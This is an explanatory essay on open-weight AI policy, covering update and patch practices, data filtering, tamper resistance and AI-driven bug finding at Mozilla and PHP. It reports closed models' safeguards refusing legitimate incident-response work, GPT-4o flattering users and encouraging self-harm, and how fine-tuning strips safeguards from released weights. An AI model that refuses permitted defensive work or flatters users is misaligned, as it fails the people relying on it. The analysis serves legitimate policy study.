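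The signatories concede that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because developers lose control of them and modified copies are hard to trace, though they do not discuss biology. They still oppose a ban. They argue that attackers already use advanced AI, so defenders need models of comparable ability to detect attacks, simulate them and respond. They add that criminals can also breach or misuse closed models, that outsiders may not notice when one fails, and that if a few companies hold all the advanced models, each becomes a single point of failure. The signatories also expect public testing to improve safety, and ask the government to pay for computing power and shared testing tools and to avoid "premature restrictions".

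Their best example is the defence of Hugging Face. Its security team had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions by the intruder and first tried leading closed models. The providers' safeguards blocked the requests because the logs were full of real attack commands and the safeguards could not distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The team then ran GLM-5.2, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Z.ai, on its own servers. This let the team finish work that would usually take days in hours, without sending the stolen credentials in the logs outside the company. Fortune (2026) later reported that the models that had refused much of the work were Anthropic's Opus and Fable.

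Three days after the letter, Nvidia and dozens of partners cited the case when they launched an alliance for open security tools. Nvidia's *Industry Leaders Unite in Open Secure AI Alliance* says GLM-5.2 helped contain the intrusion as well as analyse it, which goes further than Hugging Face's account. Hugging Face also said its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed models.

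The case also does not show that open weights were the only remedy. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) suggests that closed providers could give identified emergency teams special access that is logged and later reviewed. Commey adds that nobody has measured how often safeguards block legitimate security work. Still, the model that worked when the defenders needed help was one they could run themselves.

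Amodei replied on 27 July in *Our position on open-weights models*, on Anthropic's website. He denied that the company had ever sought a ban and called open-weight models without dangerous capabilities "a public good". He wrote that stopping American businesses from using Chinese models would not stop criminals, who seldom operate as legitimate American businesses. He worried most that authoritarian governments would build the most powerful models, whether or not they published the weights. His second worry was misuse. He asked for tighter controls on chip exports to China and action against companies that train on rivals' outputs on an industrial scale. He also wanted compulsory safety tests for all sufficiently capable models, open or closed, in every country including China.

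He agreed with the signatories that open weights widen access, increase competition in some uses and give customers more control. But he rejected the claim that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, and thought the opposite at least as likely. In biology, he argued, a sufficiently capable model might let someone quickly turn a virus into a weapon with widely available materials, while defence would take years even in the best case. He cited Operation Warp Speed, the American programme to speed up covid vaccines. The first vaccines arrived within a year of the virus's discovery, but producing and delivering enough for everyone took much longer, and people kept dying in the meantime.

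The example depends on an ability that nobody has demonstrated in a laboratory. Amodei's answer is that this ability should be tested for before models are released, "not assumed in advance". Tests can measure how much a model helps someone plan an attack, but he also wants to know how fast a country would distribute a vaccine and how many people want to start an epidemic, which tests cannot measure.

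Neither side wants a general ban, so they are closer than the publicity suggested. They differ over what should happen when a model fails a test. Amodei praises only models without dangerous capabilities, and the leading open-weight models have been gaining dangerous hacking capabilities. A compulsory test with consequences for failing could therefore block the releases that the signatories most want to protect.

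Both sides also have money at stake. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* observes that Nvidia sells more chips when more companies run models. Microsoft and Amazon rent out the computers to run them on. Anthropic sells access to closed models, and free rivals push its prices down, though Amodei denies that he aims to protect the business. OpenAI and Google fit the pattern less well, because they signed even though they earn most of their AI revenue from closed models. Both also publish open-weight models.

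Commey shows how commercial interests could distort decisions about releasing a model. A company that profits from restricting a model may restrict it too much because the harm falls on the defenders it shuts out, and a company that profits from releasing one may release too much because the misuse harms other people. These motives don't make a company's arguments wrong, but they are a good reason to want evidence from someone else.

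### Three groups who gain from a release

Commey separates sophisticated attackers, such as state agencies, from opportunists who would do nothing without an easy tool. A state agency that cannot download a model may steal it, copy its behaviour or use a foreign one. A small defender often has none of these options, so withholding a model could delay the defender longer than the state agency.

In his model, the gain that a group can expect from a release, measured t years later, is

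gain = q × e^(−λt)

where q is how useful the model is to the group and λ is the rate at which its members would otherwise find a substitute. Commey's starting values are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, a release gives the attackers 39 per cent of q and the defenders 50 per cent. For opportunists with no other route, λ is close to zero and the gain is nearly 100 per cent. A release can thus help defenders more than it helps spies and still help petty criminals most of all.

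Commey chose the rates for illustration and says nobody has measured them. The formula also counts access to a model, which doesn't make a defender safer until a patch is in place. But the formula shows why both sides can describe the same release accurately and still disagree about it. The letter's signatories are thinking of the small defender, while Amodei is thinking of the loner.

### Hacking

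The security researcher Joshua Saxe expects defenders to gain more from AI than attackers. In *Restrictive AI cyber policy around both closed and open models*, Saxe (2026) points out that defenders far outnumber attackers, have more computing power, and control the software under attack, which they can check before release. Skilled attackers could already get into almost any organisation, so better tools help them less. He also notes that AI has been able to write deceptive messages for years without transforming crime.

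A theory by Ben Garfinkel and Allan Dafoe gives some support to this optimism. Imagine a program with ten vulnerabilities. Attackers and defenders each find any given one with probability p, independently, and defenders patch what they find. The chance that attackers hold at least one unpatched vulnerability is

1 − (1 − p(1 − p))¹⁰

If p is 1 per cent, this is about 9 per cent, because attackers rarely find anything. At 50 per cent it reaches 94 per cent. At 99 per cent it falls back to about 9 per cent, because the defenders have found nearly everything too. So if a new model improves both sides equally, attackers may benefit first and defenders later.

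Real programs keep acquiring new vulnerabilities, and many owners do not install the patches. Murphy and Stone (2025) summarise the theory in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, but think it describes few companies other than those like Google. A British government survey they cite found that only 32 per cent of businesses had a policy of applying security updates within two weeks. Many firms without such a policy have been safe because criminals lacked the time to attack them all. With AI, each additional attack takes less work, so Murphy and Stone expect these firms to be attacked much more often.

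In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Lohn (2025) collected nine standard arguments that hacking favours attackers and nine that it favours defenders. He considered how AI would affect each and concluded that there is no single answer to whether AI favours attackers or defenders.

Events in the autumn of 2026 were just as hard to interpret. A rush of critical vulnerabilities became public in what people called "Black October". In *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, Lambert (2026) reconsidered his support for open models. Emergency teams were overstretched, but Lambert thought this might mean the system was working. More disclosures could mean that attackers are finding more vulnerabilities, or that defenders are finding them first.

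Anthropic first offered its Mythos model only to selected critical infrastructure companies, so that they could find and patch their own vulnerabilities, according to the Stimson Center's *We Can't Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power*. This does little for the businesses that Murphy and Stone worry about.

### Biology and fake images

A computer virus needs a vulnerable machine, which its owner can patch in minutes. People cannot become immune to a disease that quickly. A contagious disease spreads by itself, as Amodei's essay stresses, while detection, vaccination and treatment all require large numbers of people to organise quickly. Giving everyone the same model does not remove the delay in organising that response.

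Besides using vaccines, defenders in biology can screen orders for synthetic DNA, which works no matter which model the attacker consulted. This defence is still weak in the United States. Amodei cites an MIT study in which 36 of 38 suppliers filled an order containing the sequence of the 1918 influenza virus, and he notes that no federal rule requires suppliers to screen orders.

Some people who take the biological danger seriously would still wait before restricting open weights. In Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, the blogger Scott Alexander argues that most bioterrorists are incompetent and that AI will make them twice as effective before it makes them a thousand times as effective, so a small attack would alarm governments into acting before a large one. He admits that attacks are so rare that the small one might never come. His argument applies better to hacking,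 because hackers attack constantly and each attack usually does limited damage. Banning open weights after a first biological attack would also not remove the copies people had already downloaded.

Fake sexual images are the simplest case, though neither the signatories nor Amodei discuss them. Wide access clearly favours the offender here, because a girl whose classmate has made a nude picture of her gains nothing from having the same model. Software that detects such pictures may help a website remove them, but detection doesn't require everyone to have the model that makes them.

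### Kind, degree or mixture

Open-weight models differ from earlier open-source software mainly in how they combine two kinds of harm. Older software has also hurt both its users and strangers, through its faults and through what people use it to do. But nearly all the harm from a browser comes from faults, while nearly all the harm from Metasploit comes from use. An open-weight model causes both kinds on a large scale, in fields as different as programming and pornography. Nobody has measured the share of each, though the worst recorded harm, the sexual images, comes almost entirely from use. A policy that addresses only faults will therefore miss much of the danger, and one that addresses only harmful use will neglect problems such as a hospital running a faulty copy.

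Models also differ in degree, since they supply more skill and act with less supervision than any earlier open tool. Such differences could become large enough to count as a difference in kind. That would happen if a model enabled an untrained person to start an epidemic, because neither encryption nor Metasploit ever gave one person the power to kill on that scale.

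## Can a released model be repaired or withdrawn, as a browser can?

Google can repair most copies of Chrome within weeks of learning about a fault. A developer who finds a fault in an open-weight model can publish a better version, but cannot fix the copies people already have. This is partly because Chrome has an automatic updater and a file of weights does not, and partly because users of the two want different things, which an updater would not change.

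### How Chrome and Firefox deliver a fix

Chromium's *Life of a Security Issue* describes what happens when an outsider finds a vulnerability in Chrome. The finder reports it through a private form, and only a few people who need to know can read the report. A member of the security team reproduces the fault, rates its severity, works out which versions have it and assigns it to a developer. The developer writes a fix and a test that will fail if the fault returns. The security team then decides whether to add the fix to the version already in use or let it wait for the next one. A panel may also pay the finder a reward.

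Google compiles the repaired browser and signs it by attaching a code that only the holder of Google's secret key can produce. The updater on each computer checks this signature, so a criminal who hijacks the connection cannot pass off malware as an update. Chrome downloads the new version in the background and switches to it when the user restarts the browser. The release notes describe the fault in about one line. The Chromium project normally makes the full report public 14 weeks after the developer marks the fault as fixed.

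A fix enters Chromium's public code before most users receive it, so anyone who watches the code can work out the fault from the repair and attack browsers that don't have it yet. Google has therefore kept shortening the wait. Mason and Ravichandran (2026), who work on Chrome, write in *Get features faster with Chrome's two-week release cycle* that Google had issued a new version every four weeks since 2021 and added weekly security updates in 2023. It moved to a two-week cycle on 8 September 2026, with Chrome 153. In *Fresher features, faster fixes*, Mason and Ravichandran give the growing number of patches as one reason, since AI tools now help people find more faults. Google sends each version to a small share of users first, in case it causes trouble. An older edition of Chromium's *Chrome Release Cycle* estimated that a version generally reached everyone in one to two weeks.

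Firefox moved to a two-week release schedule with Firefox 155 on 1 September, a week before Chrome did. Under the old four-week schedule, Mozilla had to issue many unplanned extra releases, including six for Firefox 152, according to its *Firefox new release cadence and what to expect* (2026). It will still issue extra releases when necessary. Mozilla's *Security Bug Life Cycle* asks developers to fix the most critical faults within two weeks, partly because some outside researchers set a deadline of 60 or 90 days for publishing what they find.

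Updates inconvenience even the people they protect. Questions to Firefox's support forum rise by about 30 per cent in the ten days after a release, mostly about moved buttons, missing data and crashes. Most users tolerate this because the update installs automatically.

### Android's longer route

A fix for an Android phone has to pass through more companies. Google lists new vulnerabilities in a security bulletin, and promised in the March edition to publish the corresponding source code within 48 hours (Google, 2026). Makers of chips and other components repair their own parts. In April, for example, Google listed a fault in a component that stores secret keys, and left suppliers such as Thales and STMicroelectronics to rate its severity in their products. The phone's manufacturer then has to combine these fixes and test them on each model it still supports. Some mobile carriers also test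 the update before they approve it. Fortune (2016) reported that new versions of Android were held up at these stages, because manufacturers could decline to pass them on and carriers often took a long time.

Google has redesigned Android twice to shorten the route updates take to phones. Project Treble, which arrived with Android 8 in 2017, put a stable interface between Android and the chip maker's hardware-specific code, so a manufacturer could install a new Android version without waiting for the chip maker to rewrite that code. Project Mainline, introduced with Android 10 in 2019, turned some parts of the system into modules that Google updates directly through Google Play, bypassing the manufacturer and carrier. This brings those parts close to the browser model. Mainline doesn't cover chip-specific drivers, so fixes for those still take the old route.

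Many phones remain out of date. Sharma's *Android 17 is barely making a dent* (2026) reports that in October 2026 43.6 per cent of active devices ran Android 13 or older, while Android 17, available since June, had reached 1 per cent. PCWPlus' *Kétségbe ejtő, mennyire nem frissítik androidos mobiljaikat az emberek* puts Android 13 alone at 11.8 per cent, which leaves about 32 per cent on Android 12 or older. Google stopped supporting Android 12 in the spring of 2025, as heise's *Version distribution* reported at the time. Since there are more than three billion active Android devices, over 900 million probably run a version that no longer gets Google's regular patches, though some of them still receive Mainline modules. The count only includes devices that contact Google Play, so it misses uncertified ones like those in the BadBox network.

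There is little sign that whole new versions of Android spread faster than they used to. When Fortune wrote about the problem in March 2016, the most used version was 16 months old. Android 16 was also 16 months old when it ranked first in Google's October 2026 figures, but it may have taken the lead earlier, because Google had published no figures since December 2025.

Android devices can receive security patches without a new version of the operating system. Deng, Acar and colleagues (2026), in *Unveiling the Global Landscape of Android Security Updates*, analysed 567,000 update records for 904 devices from six manufacturers and found that the timing of patches differed notably by manufacturer, type of device and region. They also found that attackers could easily exploit about 90 per cent of the vulnerabilities on unpatched devices without any action by the owner.

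For a decade Google published a bulletin of Android fixes every month, but in 2025 it switched to "risk-based" updates, as Android Authority's *Google wants to make Android phones safer* (2025) reported. The most urgent fixes still come out monthly, while many others now wait for a quarterly release. Manufacturers can see patches up to three months early instead of one, according to GrapheneOS, a security-focused version of Android. This gives them longer to prepare, but also leaves more time for a patch to leak. In Divested's *Android Patch Gap Absurdity* (2026), a developer critical of these delays traced a fault in SQLite, a small open-source database that Android includes. Google's fix for Android came out 339 days after the original repair. GrapheneOS had adopted a repaired version eight months before Google did, so openness let a small project fix its own copy without waiting. This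 is a single case chosen to make a point, though the developer considers such delays close to normal.

### What happens to the old copies of a model

With a closed model, the developer can act even faster than a browser maker. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) compares two of OpenAI's releases. In April 2025 an update made GPT-4o flatter its users excessively and encourage self-harm. OpenAI restored the previous version on its own servers, and users had nothing to install. It could not have done the same with its open-weight model, gpt-oss-120b, which people were downloading more than three million times a month.

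A new version of an open-weight model is a separate file. The old file keeps working, and so do all the variants fine-tuned from it. Anyone who wants the improvement in a fine-tuned variant has to repeat the fine-tuning on the new weights and test the result. That fine-tuning may undo the improvement because, as Tse and colleagues point out, fine-tuning on harmless data can accidentally weaken a model's safeguards. A browser patch usually changes only a few lines of code, but new weights may change answers that had nothing to do with the flaw. Even a hospital that wants a safer model therefore has reason to hesitate, since it would have to repeat its own checks.

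Companies that run models for others can withdraw the copies they serve, and model hubs can stop offering a file. Withdrawal by hosts has the most effect on very large models, because few people can run them themselves. For the same reason, Tse and colleagues expect direct misuse of these models to come mainly from well-resourced groups. But such a group can publish an altered copy, so people who couldn't modify the model themselves can still benefit from the changes.

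People who have a model's weights can also remove its safeguards. A safer new version therefore protects the public only from users who choose to install it and leave its safeguards in place.

A simple calculation shows how different this is from a browser update. Suppose that 1,000,000 copies of a browser have a dangerous fault, and that half of the remaining unpatched copies update each week. After t weeks, the number left is

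U(t) = 1,000,000 × (1/2)^t

Suppose 1,000 people want the unsafe version of a model because it helps them blackmail classmates or break into companies. The developer publishes a safer version, and everyone else switches to it.

| Weeks after the fix | Browsers still unpatched | Misusers who can keep the unsafe model |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,000,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 | 500,000 | 1,000 |
| 4 | 62,500 | 1,000 |
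| 14 | About 61 | 1,000 |

Hardly any vulnerable browsers would remain at 14 weeks, when Chromium would publish the details of the fault. In practice more would remain, since some people turn updates off and some machines are too old to receive them. Faster updating would still help; if half the remaining browsers updated every day, the last one would be safe after about 20 days. No update speed would affect the 1,000 misusers, because they are avoiding the update on purpose.

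Updates for open-weight models can still be useful. A company that uses a model to answer customers' questions would want to know if criminals could trick the model into revealing customers' data, and would probably install a better version if it knew one existed. At the moment, the company has to find this out for itself. A notification system like those for ordinary software could greatly reduce harm from faults, but it wouldn't reduce harm from use.

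### Was the power to withdraw a model worth much?

In *Is Open-Source AI Really the Dangerous Path?*, Raffi Krikorian (2026), Mozilla's chief technology officer, argues that people who worry about irreversible release overrate the power to revoke access. Three years earlier, Amodei had told the US Congress that advanced open-source AI was on a "very dangerous path", partly because nobody can revoke access to published weights. Krikorian replies that the power to revoke access comes from the contract for using a company's servers, not from the model. A company can therefore cut off only its own customers, and the people Amodei fears "were never customers". Krikorian adds that most of the laboratories publishing leading open-weight models are beyond the US government's reach, and that Hugging Face already hosts two million open models.

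The claim about customers is too sweeping. The Chinese state hackers Anthropic reported in 2025 were using Claude, as was the criminal who broke into hundreds of firewalls, so Anthropic could close their accounts. But Krikorian is right that they could then switch to a downloaded model only a few months behind, so each strong open-weight release makes the power to revoke access less valuable. An American rule that kept American models closed would do little about weights that a Chinese company has already published.

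His argument also leaves out that this power is more ordinarily used to protect the customers themselves. OpenAI withdrew the GPT-4o update because it was harming ChatGPT users, and for them the contract worked much like Chrome's updater.

### Filtering the training data

Developers cannot recall weights, so the most useful defences are those they build in before release. The simplest idea is to leave dangerous material out of the training data, so that the model never learns it and nobody can recover it by removing a safeguard.

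The best-known test is *Deep Ignorance* (2025), by Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues. They trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch after filtering out text that might help someone make a biological weapon. The filtering used less than 1 per cent as much computing power as the training. The resulting models had much less knowledge of the subject and withstood thousands of steps of further training intended to add it, whereas safeguards added to a finished model usually fail within dozens of steps. Tse and colleagues, summarising this and similar studies, report no loss of performance on unrelated tasks.

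These are the strongest results for any defence of open weights, but they have serious limits. The filter also removed many harmless documents. The filtered models could still answer questions about biological threats when given a textbook or scientific paper containing the answer, which matters because people increasingly connect models to web search. The models withstood thousands of training steps, but Casper and colleagues note that an attacker might complete that many in minutes, for tens of dollars. Finding suitable training material could be a bigger obstacle, but they consider it unclear how much it would slow an attacker.

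Filtering also works better against some dangers than others. Casper and colleagues, whose review shares several authors with *Deep Ignorance*, conclude that filtering can remove knowledge of a whole scientific field but does little against simpler tendencies, such as producing abuse or complying with harmful requests. It has also failed for narrower scientific topics, and the filter OpenAI applied to gpt-oss was ineffective. Developers seldom publish how much data they removed, so it is hard to say why one filter succeeds and another fails.

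Hacking is a particularly difficult case because repairing a vulnerability takes much of the same knowledge as exploiting it. Casper and colleagues consider it an open question whether filtering can limit a dangerous ability so closely tied to a useful one. A filter strict enough to hamper attackers might also leave defenders with a worse model.

### Making safeguards harder to remove

Other researchers try to add safeguards to a model after it has learned something dangerous. Some use "unlearning", which trains a finished model to lose a particular piece of knowledge, and others train it to resist later attempts to change its behaviour. This work, known as tamper resistance, aims to make misuse so laborious that most people give up. Casper and colleagues accept that nobody can make misuse impossible, since enough further training will undo any safeguard.

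Methods for making a released model resist retraining have worked poorly so far. Their inventors often report that a model withstood thousands or tens of thousands of training examples, but when other researchers tested the methods, the best lasted only several hundred training steps. This is partly because each inventor prepares the model for a narrow set of attacks, and an attacker can try others. Methods that hold out longer tend to damage the model's general knowledge and fluency, so developers with paying customers have little reason to use them. Tse and colleagues add that unlearning often hides knowledge instead of deleting it.

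Combining filtering with unlearning might let each cover the other's weakness. *Deep Ignorance* found that an existing unlearning method could stop a model from using dangerous information in a document it was given, which filtering alone could not do. But this protection disappeared once someone tampered with the model. Casper and colleagues know of no safeguard that prevents such use and also withstands tampering.

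### Training a model in removable parts

A developer that filters training data has to choose one set of abilities for everyone. Anthropic explains that a company that wanted one model for a vetted biosecurity laboratory and another, without advanced virology, for the public would have to train both from scratch. For a leading model, this would be prohibitively expensive.

*Modular Pretraining Enables Access Control* (2026), by researchers at Anthropic, AE Studio and elsewhere, proposes a way to get both from a single training run. Its method, GRAM, adds modules to the network and assigns each a sensitive subject. During training, it directs what the model learns about virology, for example, into the virology module and away from the rest of the weights. The developer can then remove that module. In tests on models with 50 million to 5 billion parameters, what remained behaved much like a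 model trained on filtered data.

A developer could publish such a model without its most dangerous modules and offer the full version only to approved users on its own servers. Defenders could then keep using abilities that filtering would remove for everyone. Amodei, writing for Anthropic, called the research promising, though his company helped produce it.

The main doubt is whether the GRAM results would hold at scale, since the largest open-weight models have more than 500 times as many parameters as the largest model tested. Hacking may again be harder to isolate than virology, because it is difficult to put attack skills in a module and leave ordinary programming outside it. Even if the separation works perfectly, the published part is only as safe as a filtered model, so users could still give it the missing information or train it further. The developer also has to keep the withheld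 module secret, because if a thief published it, anyone could add it back to the model.

### Releasing in stages

A developer can also give access in stages, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3, and check for problems before publishing the weights. Until then, the developer can still see how people use the model, change it for everyone or cancel the release. Publishing the weights cannot be undone, but a developer who waits can still choose whether to open the model.

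The early stages of a release are better at revealing accidents than misuse. A model that gives bad medical advice will probably do so while the developer is monitoring it, but a criminal who knows that the developer keeps logs may wait until the model can be downloaded. A developer that delays the download also risks a competitor publishing first.

Casper and colleagues discuss several technical ways to release a model that fall between closed and open. In one, users run most of the model themselves while the developer keeps a few layers on its own servers. Communication between the two parts slows the model down, and researchers don't yet know how easily an outsider could reconstruct the missing layers. Another would let the model run only on approved hardware, which smaller developers might be unable to afford. Developers could also publish an encrypted model that works only on inputs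 they have encrypted themselves. Current software can do this only for models with tens of millions of parameters, far fewer than even Llama 3.2 1B has. These arrangements can only help before full release, because a user who depends on the developer's servers or permission doesn't really have an open-weight model.

### Deciding before release

Browser makers can learn from use because they can correct their mistakes later, but publishers of weights need a way to decide in advance whether to release a model. Tse and colleagues' framework sorts open-weight models into three zones. A model is in the green zone, and may be published, if its risk would remain acceptable even after people had modified it for harmful purposes. A yellow-zone model needs extra precautions, such as staged release or access for approved researchers only. For a red-zone model, the developer must reduce the risk and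 assess it again before publishing.

To place a model in a zone, the developer considers where people will use it, who might misuse it, what it can do and how well society could cope. Potential misusers range from ordinary people who use the model unmodified to organisations with resources comparable to the developer's. Tse and colleagues want the developer to assume the most capable misuser, and to judge the model by what such an organisation could make it do after modifying it. OpenAI attempted this in its worst-case test of gpt-oss. As of March 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other leading open-weight model whose developer had reported such a test before release.

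The yellow zone is the hardest to apply. For closed models, developers would manage moderate risk by checking customers' identities, filtering requests and monitoring use, but these measures stop working once the weights are public. Tse and colleagues acknowledge this and add that the remaining risk is harder to estimate for open weights, because tests can make a safeguard look more durable than it is. A developer can keep a yellow model behind controlled access, but releasing the weights requires lasting defences, and neither filtering the training data nor tamper resistance is reliable enough yet for a strong hacking model.

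The framework also leaves a lot to the developer's judgement. It gives no formula for weighing a model's abilities against society's defences, and companies applying it would be assessing their own products. If a developer learns after release that a model belonged in the red zone, Tse and colleagues can recommend only measures outside the model, such as withdrawing hosted copies, repairing the software it can attack or screening orders for synthetic DNA.

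## Does public scrutiny make open models safer?

Developers of open-weight models have good reason to find faults before release, because they cannot fix the copies people download. Open-source programmers have long argued that openness helps, because if enough people read the code, someone will soon notice each fault and someone will know how to repair it. The American programmer Eric Raymond popularised this argument in the late 1990s and called it Linus's law, after Linus Torvalds.

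The argument has a simple mathematical form. If each of n reviewers independently has a probability p of noticing a fault, the chance that at least one of them does is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

If each reviewer independently has a 1 per cent chance of finding a flaw, two reviewers have a 2 per cent chance of finding it between them, 100 have a 63 per cent chance and 300 have a 95 per cent chance. But this counts only the people who actually look, and they may be very few even when everyone is allowed to. This is how the Heartbleed bug could remain in public code for two years.

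Mark Zuckerberg applied the argument to AI in his July 2024 essay *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, which began with Linux's victory over closed Unix systems. He separated unintended harm from deliberate misuse, and argued that open models should be safer against the first because outsiders can examine them, as they examine open-source software. Against misuse, he argued that large institutions with more computing power could hold small criminals in check. So even in his own account, public scrutiny mainly reduces unintended harm. A year later he was less confident about openness, as Nolan reported in *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful about what we choose to open-source’* (2025).

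Nobel and colleagues think the comparison with software partly holds. Anyone can attack an open-weight model, check its answers for prejudice and publish the results, whereas the maker of a closed model decides who may test it and how. But outsiders can't run tests that require knowing how the developer made the model.

### What studies of open and closed software found

Researchers have found some evidence that open-source projects repair faults faster, but little evidence that their code has fewer or less severe faults. *An Empirical Analysis of Software Vendors' Patch Release Behavior* (Arora, Krishnan and colleagues, 2010) found that open-source vendors released patches sooner than closed-source ones. It also found that publishing a vulnerability made a vendor about two and a half times as likely to release a patch at any given moment. Among the faults that Google's Project Zero, a team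 that looks for vulnerabilities in widely used software, reported between 2019 and 2021, Linux developers took an average of 25 days to fix each one, compared with 69 for Apple and 83 for Microsoft. The Linux average comes from only about 25 faults, and a fix to the kernel still has to reach people's phones and servers.

Guido Schryen's *Is Open Source Security a Myth?* (2011) compared 17 widely used open and closed programs. He found no significant difference in how severe their vulnerabilities were, and concluded that patching depended more on the vendor's policy than on whether the code was open.

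*Secure Open Source Collaboration* (2009), a study of the Linux kernel by Meneely and Williams, found that files changed by nine or more developers were 16 times as likely to contain a vulnerability as files changed by fewer. Having many contributors therefore doesn't guarantee that code is safe. The finding doesn't refute Linus's law, because the people who write code are not the same as the people who review it, and complicated files tend to have both more developers and more faults.

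All these comparisons leave out the faults a company finds and fixes quietly, because nobody can count them. Braun and Kerschbaumer (2026), in *Firefox Security & Privacy Newsletter 2026 Q3*, warn against judging security by the number of published vulnerabilities, because vendors do not have to publish the ones they discover themselves. A project that reports its faults can therefore look less secure than one that hides them.

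### How Firefox turns scrutiny into repairs

Anyone can read Firefox's code, report a bug in its public database or propose a fix, which an experienced developer reviews. Mozilla treats security bugs differently, much as Google does with Chrome, and usually keeps the detailed reports private until several months after it ships the fix. The delay gives criminals less help while still letting the public check the work eventually.

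Mozilla has also offered rewards for reports of serious vulnerabilities since 2004, when the sum was 500 dollars, and raised it to 3,000 in 2010. The reward gives researchers a reason to report a vulnerability to Mozilla when they could sell it to a spy agency or spend their time on other work. Finally, the reports lead to fixes because Mozilla employs engineers who reproduce the fault, write a patch and ship it.

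Making code public allows people to examine it but doesn't ensure that anyone will. A small library that thousands of companies use, but none pays for, may get almost no scrutiny even though its code is as open as Firefox's.

### AI models start reading the code

Until recently, maintainers mostly regarded AI-written security reports as a nuisance, because anyone could generate a convincing report in seconds that might take a maintainer hours to disprove. Mozilla tried older models such as GPT-4 on its own code but gave up because they raised too many false alarms.

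The reports became much better in early 2026. Anthropic sent Mozilla 112 reports over two weeks, and Mozilla fixed 22 security flaws as a result, according to Axios' *Mozilla fixes 22 security flaws flagged by Anthropic's AI* (2026). The same round of testing, which used Claude Opus 4.6, found more than 500 previously unknown flaws across open-source projects.

Mozilla then built its own system, which its engineers describe in *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview*. They direct a model to one file, tell it that the file contains a bug, and ask it to find the bug and write a test that triggers it. The system runs the test, which usually rules out wrong guesses before anyone has to read them, and removes duplicates. People then judge how serious each bug is, write the patch and review it.

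Mozilla fixed 20 to 30 security bugs a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 alone. It found 271 of the 423 with Mythos Preview, an early version of Anthropic's restricted model, and fixed those in Firefox 150. Outsiders reported 41, and Mozilla found the other 111 by other means, including other AI models and older automatic tools. Some of the bugs were 15 or 20 years old. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

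Mozilla later rated 180 of the 271 bugs as high severity, 80 as moderate and 11 as low. When Mozilla first announced the bugs, SecurityWeek had wrongly inferred that many were probably minor, because the official advisory credited only three vulnerabilities to Claude. Even with a high-severity bug, an attacker usually needs to combine several faults to take over someone's computer, because Firefox confines web pages to a restricted process. Mozilla also saw the model repeatedly try one kind of escape from this process that its engineers had already blocked by redesigning part of the browser.

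Firefox's experience partly supports and partly undermines Linus's law. More scrutiny quickly found more faults. But the public had been free to look for two decades, and when Mozilla announced the 271 bugs, it said that it had seen none that an elite human researcher couldn't have found. Skilled attention had been scarce, and most of the new attention came from Mozilla's own staff and computers. Outsiders supplied about a tenth of April's fixes, although their 41 reports alone exceeded Mozilla's monthly total for 2025.

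Firefox's technology chief, Bobby Holley, said that the defects are "finite" and that defenders can "finally find them all" (The Next Web: *Mozilla patched 271 Firefox bugs found by Anthropic’s Mythos*), but it is too early to tell whether he is right. Six months later, Firefox 159 fixed 167 vulnerabilities, 108 of them high-severity (Security NEXT: *ブラウザ最新版「Firefox 159」が公開*, 2026). This count is hard to compare with earlier ones because Mozilla had begun listing internally discovered memory faults individually instead of grouping dozens together. Developers also keep adding code, and better models may find faults that Mythos missed.

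### PHP, where people saw the fault and left it

Few open-source projects have a staff like Mozilla's. By some estimates, more than 70 per cent of websites use PHP, an open-source programming language. A small group of volunteers and paid contractors handles its vulnerabilities, according to *How the PHP Security Team Handles Your Reports* (Daubois, 2026). One of them reads every report and tries to reproduce the fault before the team gives a verdict.

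In October 2026 the PHP project repaired two faults that could let an attacker run code on a web server without logging in. An outside audit had drawn attention to one of them in 2024. Greig (2026), in *PHP says AI review of critical bugs first sparked alarm in August*, reports that after the audit, work on the repair repeatedly stalled and restarted over several months. Every repair the team considered risked breaking existing websites or required changes to many other people's extensions, and the team, which decided by consensus, could not agree. Nobody had yet shown that an attacker could use the fault to take over a server, and the few developers who understood that part of the code had other work.

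On 11 August 2026, the security firm Calif reported both faults after a review with AI tools, and made clear how dangerous they were. OpenAI and two other companies found the same faults independently. PHP's developers then made the repair their top priority and released it 71 days later. By then rumours were spreading and Calif had accidentally published a video of its attack. One distributor had also shipped the fix early, which gave anyone who examined it a head start. Hundreds of websites went offline as their owners hurried to respond.

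PHP's reviewers had found the fault twice, as Linus's law predicts, but in 2024 the project lacked time, money and a way to make a hard decision. The repair will not reach everyone. One analysis identified 5.1 million internet addresses running PHP, and at least 758,000 of them reported a version too old to receive the patch. In November the developers fixed seven more critical faults, one of which resulted from an incomplete repair in October, according to *PHP Patches Seven Critical RCE Vulnerabilities* (Arghire, 2026).

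AI therefore moves the bottleneck from finding faults to checking and fixing them. *Mythos and Cybersecurity*, an essay on security expert Bruce Schneier's website, reports that independent researchers found that models able to detect nearly every real bug also report plausible ones in code that is already fixed. It adds that nobody outside Anthropic knows how often Mythos does this. Mozilla can filter out false alarms with its own testing system, but a volunteer may have to read them all.

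### The NHS closes its code

Attackers can use the same models on public code. Britain's public bodies generally publish the software they write so that others can reuse and check it, but in 2026 NHS England, which runs the English health service, decided that the risk was too great. In May it told staff that "all source code repositories must be private by default", according to Digital Health News' *NHSE to move away from open source over AI security concerns* (2026). A repository stores a project's code and its history online.

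The order followed reports of vulnerabilities that the NHS received through Anthropic's programme for defenders with early access to Mythos. *Open by Default After AI* (2026), a critical guest article published by OpenSSF, an open-source security foundation, found estimates of closed repositories ranging from nearly 200 to over 850.

Terence Eden, who used to lead the health service's work on open technology, objected in *NHS goes to war against open source* (2026) that others had already copied the code. He added that AI tools can examine compiled programs and live websites just as effectively. The first objection is strong, but it applies only to code the NHS had already published. The case for publishing new code has to rest partly on the second objection, which is overstated, since source code does give an attacker some help.

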